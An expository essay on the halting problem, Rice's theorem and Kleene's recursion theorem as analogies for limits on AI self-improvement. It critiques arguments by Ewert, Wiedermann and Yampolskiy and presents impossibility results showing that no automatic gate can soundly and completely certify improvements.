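# The halting problem as an analogy for limits on AI self-improvement

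## Turing's theorem and what self-improvement means

The halting problem is the task of determining, for any computer program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. The proof grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The halting problem is the standard example of a problem in which every instance has a definite answer but no general method can compute them all.

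Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used the theorem as an analogy. For an AI system to improve itself, something has to establish how the changed version will behave, and Turing showed that no general method can predict how every program will behave. How far the analogy holds depends on what the theorem covers and what "self-improvement" means.

### Turing machines

Turing wanted a precise account of what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper, so he described an imaginary device, which the logician Alonzo Church named the Turing machine in a 1937 review. It has a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or bearing one symbol from a finite list. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies which symbol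 to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

A machine with two rules can write 010101 and so on forever. In state 1, on a blank square, it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, on a blank square, it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1. By modern convention, a machine stops when it has no rule for its current state and symbol.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and unlimited time. Without these two idealisations, Liesbeth De Mol explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some calculations would count as impossible merely because memory or time ran short. The definition therefore counts as computable many tasks that nobody will ever carry out, including some that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. This makes the negative results strong, because if a machine with unlimited tape and time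 cannot do something, no computer that anyone could build will do it either.

This last step relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a step-by-step method can. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one. But no one has found a counterexample, and other definitions of computation from the same period, built on different foundations, turned out to cover the same tasks. For the theorem, "program" and "Turing machine" are therefore interchangeable.

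The proof also depends on Turing's method of encoding a table of rules, which is a finite piece of text, as a single whole number. A number can be written on a tape, so one machine can take another machine's program as its input. Turing then constructed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and reproduces its work step by step, much as a computer runs whatever software its owner loads. A program can also receive its own text as input.

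### The halting problem and its proof

It is easy to see that a program that prints one word and ends will halt, and that a program whose only instruction is to go back to the start will not. Other short programs are harder to judge. For example, a few lines of code can search through 4, 6, 8 and so on for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and halt on finding one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program halts if and only if the conjecture is false, and no mathematician knows whether it is. A general method for solving the halting problem would settle that question, and many like it, mechanically.

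A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always stops and gives the correct answer. One example is whether a given number is prime. The halting problem is undecidable, and the usual proof is by contradiction. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents this proof.

1. Suppose that a decider exists, and call it H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always stops, and its verdict is either "halts" or "runs for ever". The verdict is never wrong.
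2. Build a second program, D, with H as one of its parts. D takes the text of a program P and applies H to the case in which P runs on its own text. If the verdict is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs for ever", D stops at once.
3. D is an ordinary program. Copying a text, running H, branching on the result and looping are all within the powers of a Turing machine. So D has a text of its own.
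4. Now run D on the text of D. If H's verdict on this case is "halts", D loops, and the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "runs for ever", D stops, and the verdict is wrong again.
5. H had to return one of the two verdicts and could never be wrong. Since both verdicts are wrong, there is no such H.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument: it defeats a supposed decider by building a case that does the opposite of what the decider predicts. The name comes from a picture. List all programs down the side of a table and their texts along the top, and enter in each cell whether the program halts on that text. With invented entries, a corner of the table might look like this:

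| | text of P1 | text of P2 | text of P3 | text of P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | halts | runs on | halts | halts |
| **P2** | runs on | runs on | halts | runs on |
| **P3** | halts | halts | halts | runs on |
| **P4** | runs on | halts | runs on | runs on |
| **D** | runs on | halts | runs on | halts |

Each entry in D's row is the opposite of the corresponding entry on the main diagonal, so D's row differs from P1's in the first column, from P2's in the second, and so on. D therefore cannot be on the list, which contradicts the fact that the list contains every program. H is the only part of D whose existence was assumed, so H cannot exist.

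The construction also works on real software. Given any program that is meant to decide halting and always returns an answer, it produces a specific program D for which that answer is wrong. For example, if a candidate answers "halts" to everything, its D loops on every input, so the candidate is wrong about D. Adding the correct answer for D as a special case fixes that error, but the amended candidate is a new program and has a new D that it gets wrong.

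Turing's paper contains neither this argument nor the word "halt". His machines compute the endless digits of real numbers such as π, so a machine that works properly never stops. He called a machine circle-free if it writes infinitely many digits and circular if it writes only finitely many. This distinction differs from the one between running forever and halting, as Lucas (2021) illustrates with some small programs in *The origins of the halting problem*. A program that does nothing and stops is circular, but so is one that prints a single 0 and then runs forever without printing anything else.

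Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free. If such a tester existed, one could build a machine that goes through the whole numbers in order and uses the tester to pick out those that describe circle-free machines. It copies the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Every stage finishes, so the new machine is itself circle-free. Eventually it reaches its own number, in nth place on the list. There it must calculate the first n digits of its own output and write down the nth, which it never finds. It is therefore circular, a contradiction. Turing knew of a shorter proof, which reverses the digits as D reverses verdicts, but he thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

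From there Turing derived a second result: no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem and regard it as essentially the halting problem. Each problem can be converted into the other by treating the printing of a special symbol as the signal to stop. Deciding whether a machine is circle-free is strictly harder than either. The number of steps a program takes is enough to show that it halts, whereas a circle-free machine has to print an nth digit for every n.

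Stephen Kleene stated the halting problem in roughly its present form, with the self-referential argument, in a 1952 textbook. Martin Davis named it, and the name appears in his 1958 book. Lucas concludes that it is a mistake to credit Turing with the definition and proof. Hamkins and Nenu would allow that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, since turning the printing result into the halting result takes no substantial new idea. Their view seems fairer, though the dispute is about credit and doesn't affect the mathematics.

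### What the theorem rules out

Turing's theorem rules out any procedure for deciding whether programs halt that always stops, is never wrong and covers all programs. If any one of these requirements is dropped, a procedure can meet the other two.

Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of cases, and it means that no single procedure handles them all. For one program on one input, a correct procedure trivially exists. If one procedure prints "halts" and another prints "runs for ever", one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. So it makes no sense to call the halting of one particular program undecidable. The Goldbach search, for example, is an unsolved case rather than an undecidable one.

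Halting also becomes decidable if programs are restricted to a fixed, finite memory. A computer with such a memory has only finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats itself forever. Waiting for the repetition is hopeless in practice, however, because a memory of a million on-off switches has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is decidable but the time or memory needed grows too fast for large cases to be solved. A faster computer or a better method may help a little with an intractable problem, but neither can make an undecidable problem decidable.

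If mistakes are acceptable, a procedure can run each program for a million steps and answer "runs forever" if the program has not finished by then. It always stops and gives an answer for every program, but the answer is wrong for programs that finish later.

Finally, suppose the procedure need not always stop. It can then run the program and answer "yes" if the program halts, but it will never answer if the program runs forever. A problem is semi-decidable if some program can confirm every "yes" case, even if it may run forever on "no" cases. Halting is therefore semi-decidable, but running forever is not. If one program could confirm every case of halting and another could confirm every case of running forever, we could run them side by side until one answered. Together they would form H, which cannot exist.

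Hamkins and Nenu note that if a program is stuck in an exactly repeating loop, an observer can recognise the repetition when it occurs and conclude that the program will never halt. The difficulty lies with programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist. No method can confirm in general that such a program will never halt.

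### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result beyond halting in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He showed that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. Examples are "returns the correct sum for every pair of numbers" and "never outputs a 7".

The proof is a reduction, the standard way to show that a problem is undecidable once another problem is known to be undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as translating each instance of the old problem into an instance of the new one, so that a method for solving the new problem would also solve the old one. Suppose some program R decides a non-trivial property. Consider a program that loops forever on every input and so computes nothing. Assume it lacks the property (if it has the property,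 the same argument applies to the opposite property). Since the property is non-trivial, some program A has it.

For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that, on any input, first runs P on x, discards the result, and then does whatever A would do with Q's input. If P halts on x, Q computes exactly what A computes, so Q has the property. If P never halts on x, Q never gets past this first step and computes nothing, so it lacks the property. R could therefore determine whether P halts on x by checking whether Q has the property. This would solve the halting problem, so R cannot exist.

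Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, or whether the program finishes within a thousand steps on a given input. Length can be checked by counting, and the step limit by running the program for a thousand steps.

### Self-improvement

Self-improvement here means a process in which an AI system changes itself, or builds a new system, to perform better by a stated measure. The successor is the changed or new system that replaces the present one. Without a measure, there is no fact about whether the system improved, because a change that makes it better at chess may make it worse at translation. Three different activities fit this definition.

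One form of self-improvement is retraining. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists mostly of weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts to make the model's outputs score better. A model can take part in its own retraining by writing practice problems, attempting them and grading the attempts. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-graded ones more likely. Neither people nor the model write the new weights by hand or reason about them individually.

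A system can also improve while its weights stay fixed. Ordinary software around the model assembles its instructions, connects it to tools such as a search engine, stores its notes and determines when it should try again. A model that writes code can rewrite this software. Of the three activities, this one looks most like the setting of Turing's proof, because a program operates on the text of a program.

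In the broadest form of self-improvement, AI systems do part of the research that leads to the next model, such as writing the training code or designing and running experiments. The new model may share no weights or code with the system that helped make it. People still direct this work, although Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

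Much of the interest in self-improvement comes from the possibility that a successor could produce its own successor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the resulting runaway growth an "intelligence explosion".

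People disagree about what Turing's theorem implies for AI self-improvement. The strongest interpretation is that no machine can build a machine better than itself. A more cautious one is that machines may well build better machines, but no machine can certify every improvement. Others argue that the theorem does not apply to real AI systems, which have limited memory and time and are allowed to make mistakes. Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent.

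## The claim that no machine can build a better machine

Some writers conclude from Turing's theorem that no machine can build a machine better than itself. They use this claim to argue against the "singularity", the supposed point at which self-improving machines leave human intelligence far behind. *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), a Ukrainian article published by InternetUA in September 2026, claims that Turing refuted the idea of the singularity. The article is a reprint of an RBC-Ukraine report of the same title, which credits an article on the popular-science site Futura.

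The argument is that an artificial general intelligence would still be a computing system, so the limit that Turing found applies to it. InternetUA concludes that the singularity cannot happen. It describes the singularity as the belief, promoted by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that self-learning machines will eventually solve every problem.

If that were what the word meant, the conclusion would follow, because Turing did rule out a machine that solves every problem. But Good's intelligence explosion only requires each machine to be a better designer than the one before, and a series of machines can keep improving without any of them becoming able to do everything. Even Kurzweil accepts that the laws of physics limit computation. His forecast is extravagant but finite, since he expects machines to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than present-day civilisation.

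Anyone who uses Turing's theorem to support this claim has to connect halting with intelligence, and then explain why that connection prevents a machine from building one better than itself. The computer scientist Winston Ewert has tried to do both.

### Ewert's argument

Ewert is a proponent of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. He made his argument in a chapter of *Minding the Brain* (2023), a book published by the Discovery Institute, which promotes that view. Ewert's *Programmer*, an excerpt from the chapter, contains his conclusions, and he went through the reasoning in a two-part podcast interview in 2025. It has four steps:

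1. Any cognitive task can take the form of a question about whether some program halts.
2. A mind is therefore a partial halting detector, which answers the halting question correctly for some programs and gives no answer for the rest.
3. Only a more powerful detector can produce an accurate partial halting detector.
4. So no AI system can build a more intelligent one, and people cannot build one that equals them.

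The argument covers only problem-solving, by which Ewert means anything that comes down to answering a question. He leaves out conscious experience, such as the taste of chocolate, because he doesn't think computation alone could produce it. In Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert*, the transcript of the first half of the interview, his main example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts only if the conjecture is false. His other example, from logic, is a program that tries every possible proof that a conclusion follows from certain premises. It halts if and only if a proof exists.

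This translation is easy for any yes-or-no question that a program can already answer. The program works out the answer, then stops if it is "yes" and loops if it is "no". But Ewert's list of cognitive tasks also includes judging whether the sun is likely to rise tomorrow, which nobody can turn into a program without first choosing a theory of probability and a body of evidence. Even in mathematics, the Goldbach trick has limits. Mathematicians don't know whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A program can list such pairs, but it can never stop and report that there are no more. Still, much reasoning does fit Ewert's description, and his argument would be important even if it held only for that part.

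Ewert has two reasons for thinking that people are only partial detectors. People have not settled Goldbach's conjecture, and they have got stuck on the "busy beaver" game, in which programmers look for the largest number that a very short program can describe. They have found the answer for some of the shortest programs, but there are too many longer ones to examine. Ewert thinks this looks like an algorithm reaching its limits.

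Ewert therefore does not believe that people can solve the halting problem. The editors of Mind Matters wrote in their introduction to his excerpt that humans know when a computer will halt, but that is their view. Ewert thinks human problem-solving is algorithmic, and he said in the interview that this probably separates him from many of the book's other contributors. He also differs from the physicist Roger Penrose, who on Ewert's account saw a similar difficulty and concluded that the human mind is not computational. Ewert accepts that the mind is computational and asks what could have produced it.

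Ewert's answer depends on the claim that a detector needs a more powerful builder. In ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), a rebroadcast of both halves of the interview, he calls this the linchpin of the argument. He argues that building an AI system means building a halting detector, and that the builder has to know the detector is correct. One way to check would be to search for a program that the detector gets wrong, as one might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Whether this search ever ends is another halting question, which the builder must be able to answer. But on Ewert's reading of Turing's proof, no detector can give correct results about itself, since anyone could attach an instruction to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. He infers that a detector can verify only detectors less sophisticated than itself.

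If Ewert is right, AI systems will keep approaching human ability without matching it, and no system will start a chain of ever more intelligent successors. Ewert also concludes that natural selection could not have produced the human mind because it is a computationally simple process. He argues that something more powerful must have produced it, and that the series of more powerful algorithms cannot go back forever, so it must begin with an intelligence that is not an algorithm. He told his interviewer that the claim about builders was original to him and that few people had noticed it.

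Ewert regards the arrival of ChatGPT as a success for his view, because he had predicted that AI would become more sophisticated. But people who expect machines to overtake humans also predict progress up to the human level, so such progress cannot count in favour of either view. Ewert does accept that a singularity would refute him.

### A simple program that builds stronger detectors

A simple family of detectors is enough to test the claim about builders. Let D(T) be a program that takes any program and input, runs that program for up to T steps, and returns "halts" if it has stopped by then and "unknown" otherwise. D(T) always stops, because it never runs anything for more than T steps. It is also never wrong, because it returns "halts" only after the program has halted.

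Now write a second program, the builder, which takes the text of D(T), finds the number T and doubles it. Starting from D(1000), the builder produces D(2000), then D(4000), and so on. Here is how three of these detectors deal with four programs:

| | D(1000) | D(2000) | D(4000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stops after 700 steps** | halts | halts | halts |
| **Stops after 1,500 steps** | unknown | halts | halts |
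| **Stops after 3,000 steps** | unknown | unknown | halts |
| **Never stops** | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Each detector settles every case that its predecessor settled and some new ones, because T doubles each time and for any T there is a program that stops after exactly T + 1 steps. After 20 doublings, T is more than a billion. The series never ends, and no detector in it is complete, because for any T some programs take longer than T steps to stop and others never stop.

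The builder can only double a number in a piece of text. It settles no halting questions, but it produces a stronger detector every time it runs. No one has to check each new detector separately, because the reason D(T) is never wrong is the same for every T.

Applying Turing's diagonal argument to D(T) produces no contradiction. A program C can run D(T) on itself, loop forever if the result is "halts", and stop if the result is "unknown". If C stopped within T steps, D(T) would return "halts" and C would loop forever. So D(T) returns "unknown", and C stops after more than T steps. D(T) has failed to detect that C halts, but its answer is not wrong, and a detector with a large enough T will classify C correctly. Turing's contradiction arises only if a detector must give a definite verdict on every program.

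Ewert goes too far when he claims that no detector can correctly judge whether it will itself halt. D(T) halts on every input, so a programmer could add a rule that returns "halts" whenever the detector examines itself, and that answer would be correct. The program that defeats a detector is a different one, which someone builds from it to do the opposite of what the detector predicts.

Ewert made a similar point about extending detectors in the first half of the interview. Answering people who believe that the human mind surpasses every possible algorithm, he argued that anyone can expand a halting detector by adding another pattern of halting or non-halting programs for it to recognise. If so, every detector has a stronger successor, and the only remaining question is whether an algorithm can produce it, as an extremely simple one can in the case of D(T).

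Detectors can also be combined to make a stronger one. Suppose one detector is D(1000) and another recognises only programs whose sole instruction is to go back to the start. Each settles cases that the other cannot, so neither is more powerful, and Ewert's ranking of detectors from less to more sophisticated does not fit them. A program that runs both and returns any definite answer is stronger than either, and it never gives a wrong answer if neither of them does.

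A program a few lines long can print all possible texts in order of length. It eventually prints the text of every possible detector, including any that surpass human mathematicians. This is hopeless as a way of making AI, because there are more than 10 to the power of 141 texts of just 100 letters. But Turing's theorem does not stop a weak program from producing a strong one; the difficulty is recognising the strong one among all the others.

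### What more running time cannot do

Ewert has a good reply to the D(T) example. The detectors in the series can only confirm that programs halt, which requires only waiting long enough. However large T becomes, none of them will confirm that a program runs forever. People can do this for many programs, and much of mathematics depends on it. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, would show that a search for a counterexample never ends, which no amount of waiting could show. On this view, doubling T gives a detector more time to run programs but adds no insight.

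This is correct about D(T), but a small change to the detector weakens the reply. The detector could also record each configuration of the program (its internal state, tape contents and head position) and return "runs for ever" if one recurs. A detector with a limit of 1,000 steps will miss a loop that takes 1,500 steps to repeat, but one with a limit of 4,000 will catch it. The same builder, which still only doubles a number, now produces detectors that settle more cases of both kinds.

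A detector needs another method for programs that run forever without repeating a configuration. For example, a machine that has reached the endless blank part of its tape will never stop if its rule for a blank square is to write 1, move right and stay in the same state. No configuration recurs, because the number of 1s keeps growing. A programmer can see this and add the pattern to the detector. Logicians can extend the detector's reach by strengthening its proof system. But no finite collection of such patterns covers every program that runs forever, and there must be a reason to trust each new one.

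Ewert concentrates on that last requirement. He argues that the builder should not add something unless it can tell that the addition is correct, and that a builder able to tell this already has the intelligence the addition was meant to provide.

This claim is partly right. If a builder can prove that a detector never errs, then whenever the detector returns "runs for ever", the builder can run it and draw the same conclusion. Given unlimited time, the builder could therefore settle every case that the detector settles. In this sense, a builder gains nothing from a successor that it can prove correct. If someone taught the builder of the D(T) series why those detectors are never wrong, it could in principle do without them all.

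But "given unlimited time" is a large assumption. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle find perfect play by working through every possible game, since the official rules allow only finitely many, yet a grandmaster still plays far better than a beginner. When people call one system more intelligent than another, they usually mean that it reaches better answers with the time and memory it has. A successor can be far better at that even if its builder could eventually have settled every question it settles.

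Ewert's dilemma also assumes that the builder must know in advance that the addition is correct. But a builder that adds a pattern on a hunch may be right, and the new detector is then stronger and just as accurate. The builder has no guarantee of this, and another hunch may introduce errors. The surviving part of Ewert's argument therefore limits what a builder can know about its successor, but not how good the successor can be. That is not enough to rule out the singularity. His argument about the origin of the human mind also loses its main support, since natural selection can preserve a change without anyone knowing in advance that it is correct.

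The check that Ewert suggests also has a gap. Suppose we look for errors in a detector by running the programs it has judged. If a program judged "runs forever" halts, we have found an error. But if the detector returned "halts" for a program that runs forever, we will never find the error this way, because however long we wait, the program might still halt later. Ewert could fix this by requiring each "halts" verdict to come with a number of steps, so that someone could run the program for that long to check the verdict. Without this fix, checking a detector is harder than answering a halting question.

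### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to classify undecidable problems by how hard they are. They start from conditions that a program can always check in a finite time, such as "this program has stopped by step n", and build harder questions by putting "there is" and "for every" in front. The four lowest classes of undecidable problems look like this:

| Class | Form of the question | Example |
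|---|---|---|
| **Sigma-1** | Is there an n such that the condition holds? | Does this program ever stop? |
| **Pi-1** | Does the condition hold for every n? | Does this program run forever? |
| **Sigma-2** | Is there an n such that the condition holds for every m? | Is there a size beyond which this program stops on no input? |
| **Pi-2** | For every n, is there an m such that the condition holds? | Does this program stop on every input? |

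Each class also contains the easier problems below it. The halting problem is in Sigma-1, the class of semi-decidable problems. Whether a detector is always right when it marks a program "halts" is a Pi-2 question, because for every program it marks this way, there must be a step at which the program stops. Turing's question of whether a machine is circle-free is also in Pi-2.

Suppose a machine had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any halting question. The machine could then solve every problem in Sigma-1 and Pi-1. But Turing's diagonal argument also applies to machines with such an oracle, so they still could not solve some problems, including some in Sigma-2. An oracle for Sigma-2 problems would leave some Sigma-3 problems unsolved, and the hierarchy continues without end.

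The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used the hierarchy in 2012 to argue that faster hardware will not lead to superintelligence, by which he means any intelligence above the human level. He shares Ewert's assumption that thinking is a kind of computation but, unlike Ewert, concludes that thinking systems can in principle do more than a Turing machine.

Wiedermann starts from the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can hold at most about 10^31 bits. Because this memory is finite, any single thinking system has only finitely many configurations. Wiedermann models such a system as a finite machine that reads an endless stream of inputs and produces an endless stream of outputs.

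Thinking systems also develop over generations. To represent this, Wiedermann replaces the single machine with an infinite sequence of finite machines. Each one runs for a while and then hands over to the next, which keeps some of its predecessor's states and so inherits some of its information. The sequence can exceed the power of a Turing machine because no program has to generate it. For example, the tenth machine could contain a table of correct halting verdicts for the first ten programs, the eleventh a table for the first eleven, and so on. Each table is finite, so each machine could exist. The sequence would eventually answer every halting question, although no Turing machine could produce it.

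Wiedermann then shows that such systems form infinite hierarchies in which each solves strictly more problems than the ones below it, so in theory intelligence has no upper limit. He argues that human-level intelligence lies within Sigma-2, though he calls this an estimate and part of the discussion speculation. Since Sigma-2 contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, he concludes that even exponential growth in computing power will not solve them, let alone reach the levels above.

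The busy beaver game gives an example of this kind of growth. Among programs of length n that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, let B(n) be the largest number of steps any of them takes. If we could compute B(n), or any number at least as large, we could solve the halting problem for programs started on a blank tape by running each program of length n for that many steps. Any program still running after that would never stop. Since no program can solve this halting problem, B(n) must eventually outgrow every computable function. A computer whose speed doubled every year would therefore fall far behind B(n), as would one whose speed grew in any other computable way.

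The mathematics here is sound, but it is doubtful that it describes people. Wiedermann himself warns against judging a system's power by a model that is stronger than the system. He points out that a Turing machine can model a bacterium, but that doesn't give the bacterium the power of a Turing machine. The same caution applies to his infinite sequence. Humanity so far has consisted of finitely many generations of finite people, and nobody has found a source that could have given them an endless supply of correct halting verdicts. Placing human intelligence within Sigma-2 also only sets an upper bound on it, and Sigma-2 includes tasks as simple as multiplying two numbers.

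His model also applies equally to living things and machines. It covers artificial systems and combinations of people and instruments, such as his example of an astronomer using the Hubble telescope. A line of AI systems, each building the next and all taking in data from the world, is a sequence of the same kind. If the human line gains extra power from its open-ended development, he would need a further reason to deny the same power to the artificial one.

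The larger problem is his definition of superintelligence. In his hierarchy, one system is above another if it solves a class of problems that the other cannot solve even in principle. Most people who discuss the subject mean something more ordinary. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher who took up Good's argument, says its key idea is that a machine more intelligent than humans will also be better at designing machines. Designing a faster chip or a more efficient training method doesn't require solving an undecidable problem. A system that did such work better and faster than people would be superintelligent in Chalmers's sense, even if it had the same theoretical limits as they do.

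A similar disagreement about the word appears in the work of Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on Chalmers's article. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) claims that neither rational argument nor observation supports belief in the singularity, and classifies believers as fideists, people who believe on faith. This is a weaker charge than Ewert's, because an unsupported belief may still be true.

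Bringsjord also accepts that machines may well become superintelligent in the sense of processing information on a superhuman scale, such as machines that read everyone's email and stop crimes before they happen. He doesn't think this supports the singularity, because such machines would have no fundamentally new abilities. But Good's argument requires only a machine that designs computers better than any engineer, and a machine could do that without having what Bringsjord would count as a fundamentally new ability.

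## The claim that no machine can certify every improvement

A more cautious claim is that machines may build better machines, but no automatic judge can recognise an improvement in every case. This claim is better supported than Ewert's because Turing's and Rice's theorems are about judging programs, and it needs no further link between halting and intelligence. There is still dispute over how much a self-improving system loses if its judge is imperfect.

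### Rice's theorem and redesigned code

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed Rice's theorem among the possible obstacles to self-improvement. He had in mind a system that improves itself by brute force, searching all possible source code up to some length for a program better than its present one. The system has to test each program, and Yampolskiy argued that, by Rice's theorem, no test can tell whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a property such as being very intelligent.

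He limited the point almost immediately, writing that programs people design with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. A designer usually knows why each part of a program is there and what it will do, whereas a blind search produces programs that nobody has reason to trust. Hardly anyone expects AI to advance by trying every possible text, so this concession makes the argument much weaker in practice.

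Designed programs also raise problems about what to measure. Yampolskiy regards every change as a trade-off, and asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A system trying to become more intelligent would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do. These problems would remain even if every property of programs were decidable. A theorem about certifying improvements has to set them aside by fixing a measure in advance.

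### A candidate that defeats every gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, chose about the simplest measure possible. They treat an AI system as a program p and a proposed replacement as another program q. Each program has a score, J:

- J(p) = 1 if p, run on the input 0, stops and outputs 1.
- J(p) = 0 in every other case.

This is like an exam with no time limit and one question, whose correct answer is 1. A program fails if it gives a wrong answer or never answers. The program q improves on p if J(q) is greater than J(p), which here means that p fails and q passes.

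As with halting, waiting long enough will confirm any pass, but no program can compute J in every case.

A gate is an automatic procedure that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that no gate can have both properties.

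The proof starts with a program p that outputs 0 and stops, so J(p) = 0. Suppose that some gate, V, is both sound and complete. Now take as the candidate a program q that works as follows. On input 0, it runs V on the proposal to replace p with q. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. Because V always stops, q does too, and there are only two possibilities:

| Verdict on q | Output of q | J(q) | Is q an improvement on p? | Fault in the gate |
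|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 0 | 0 | no | not sound |
| **Reject** | 1 | 1 | yes | not complete |

The candidate is bad if V accepts it and good if V rejects it, so V is wrong either way. So no gate can be both sound and complete for J.

The candidate q finishes soon after V does, so anyone can run it and read off its score. If V is sound, we can work out the score without running q, because V must have rejected it. So q outputs 1 and is an improvement that V missed. The program C defeated D(T) in much the same way, by halting just after D(T) had failed to detect that it would. As with halting deciders, correcting the verdict on q only produces a new gate, which another candidate defeats.

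### Kleene's recursion theorem

The candidate q has to run the gate on q, so the proof must show how q can get its own text. In the proof of the halting theorem, the program D received its text as input, but here the input is always 0. A programmer can't paste the text of q into q, because the result would be longer than the text pasted in.

English has the same problem and a way around it, as this instruction shows: print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who carries it out prints the instruction itself. This works by using the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction applies to.

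Stephen Kleene proved that programs can always do this. His recursion theorem concerns any procedure f that always stops and turns one program text into another. For every such f there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes out of e. The proof is short:

1. For any program text x, let d(x) be the text of this program: "On input y, run x on its own text. If the result is a program, run that program on y." Producing d(x) only means pasting x into a template, which works even if x itself would run forever.
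2. Let g be a program that takes a text x, produces d(x) and applies f to it. Its output is f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(g).
4. On any input y, e first runs g on the text of g. The result is f(d(g)), which is f(e), because d(g) is e. Then e runs f(e) on y. So e and f(e) behave in the same way.

For the proof about gates, let f turn any text e into the program "On input 0, run V on the proposal to replace p with e; output 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects." Kleene's theorem gives a program q that behaves like f(q), so on input 0, q runs the gate V on the proposal to replace p with q. This q is the candidate the proof needs.

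Moser and colleagues show that the same construction defeats gates for any score J that depends only on what a program computes and is higher for one possible behaviour than for another. The candidate behaves in the lower-scoring way if the gate accepts it and in the higher-scoring way if the gate rejects it. Average reward in a simulated world can meet both conditions, and so can the share of questions a system eventually answers correctly.

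The proof also applies to Yampolskiy's example of chess and poker players, even if we don't rank a good chess player against a good poker player. Suppose one program counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at both games and better at one. A program that plays both games well is still better than one that plays both badly, and one such pair is enough for the proof.

### Searching for one improvement

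Requiring the gate to judge every proposal correctly may be too strict, because a self-improving system needs only one good proposal to adopt. Theorem 2 addresses the seemingly easier task of finding one.

A generator is a program that produces an endless list of proposed replacements for p. In the theorem, a searcher receives p and the full text of the generator. It must always stop, either returning one proposal from the list or reporting that it found no improvement. Anything it returns must be an improvement, and it must return something if the list contains any improvement.

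No searcher can meet both conditions for every generator. The proof by Moser and colleagues uses Kleene's theorem to construct a generator that first proposes a program q and then proposes only p, unchanged. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this generator. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0, and otherwise q outputs 1. So if the searcher returns either q or p, it returns a program that is no better than p. If it reports that it found nothing, it has missed an improvement, because q then outputs 1.

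The theorem also follows from Theorem 1 without a new self-referring program. Suppose a searcher with both guarantees existed. To judge any proposal q, we could give the searcher a generator that lists q once and then p forever. If q is an improvement, the searcher must return q, the only acceptable choice. If q is not an improvement, the searcher has nothing acceptable to return. The searcher would therefore act as a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. Searching is no easier than judging in general, because a list may contain only one proposal other than p.

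Suppose we know that p fails, for example because it outputs 0. A searcher that doesn't always have to stop can then run all the proposals in turn, a few steps at a time, adding new ones as it goes, until one outputs 1. This method never returns a bad proposal and always finds a good one if the list contains any, but it runs forever on a list without improvements. Improvement over a known failure is therefore semi-decidable for this score.

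### Gates that use chance, secrecy or people

Real judges of AI systems are often less predictable than V. A gate might make random choices, so that q could not predict its verdict with certainty. Proposition 1 of the paper covers gates that may err but must, for every pair of programs, accept a real improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and anything else with a probability of at most 1/3.

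Suppose a gate like this existed and always stopped, whatever the coins showed. Then the number of tosses for any given proposal would have a limit, because if runs of every length were possible, some endless sequence of tosses would keep the gate running forever (König's lemma). An ordinary program could therefore go through every possible sequence of heads and tails. If the gate tosses at most ten coins, there are 1,024 sequences. The program adds up the probability of acceptance and accepts if it is at least 1/2. Its verdicts are always correct, since the probability is never between 1/3 and 2/3. The program would then be a sound and complete gate that doesn't use chance, which Theorem 1 rules out.

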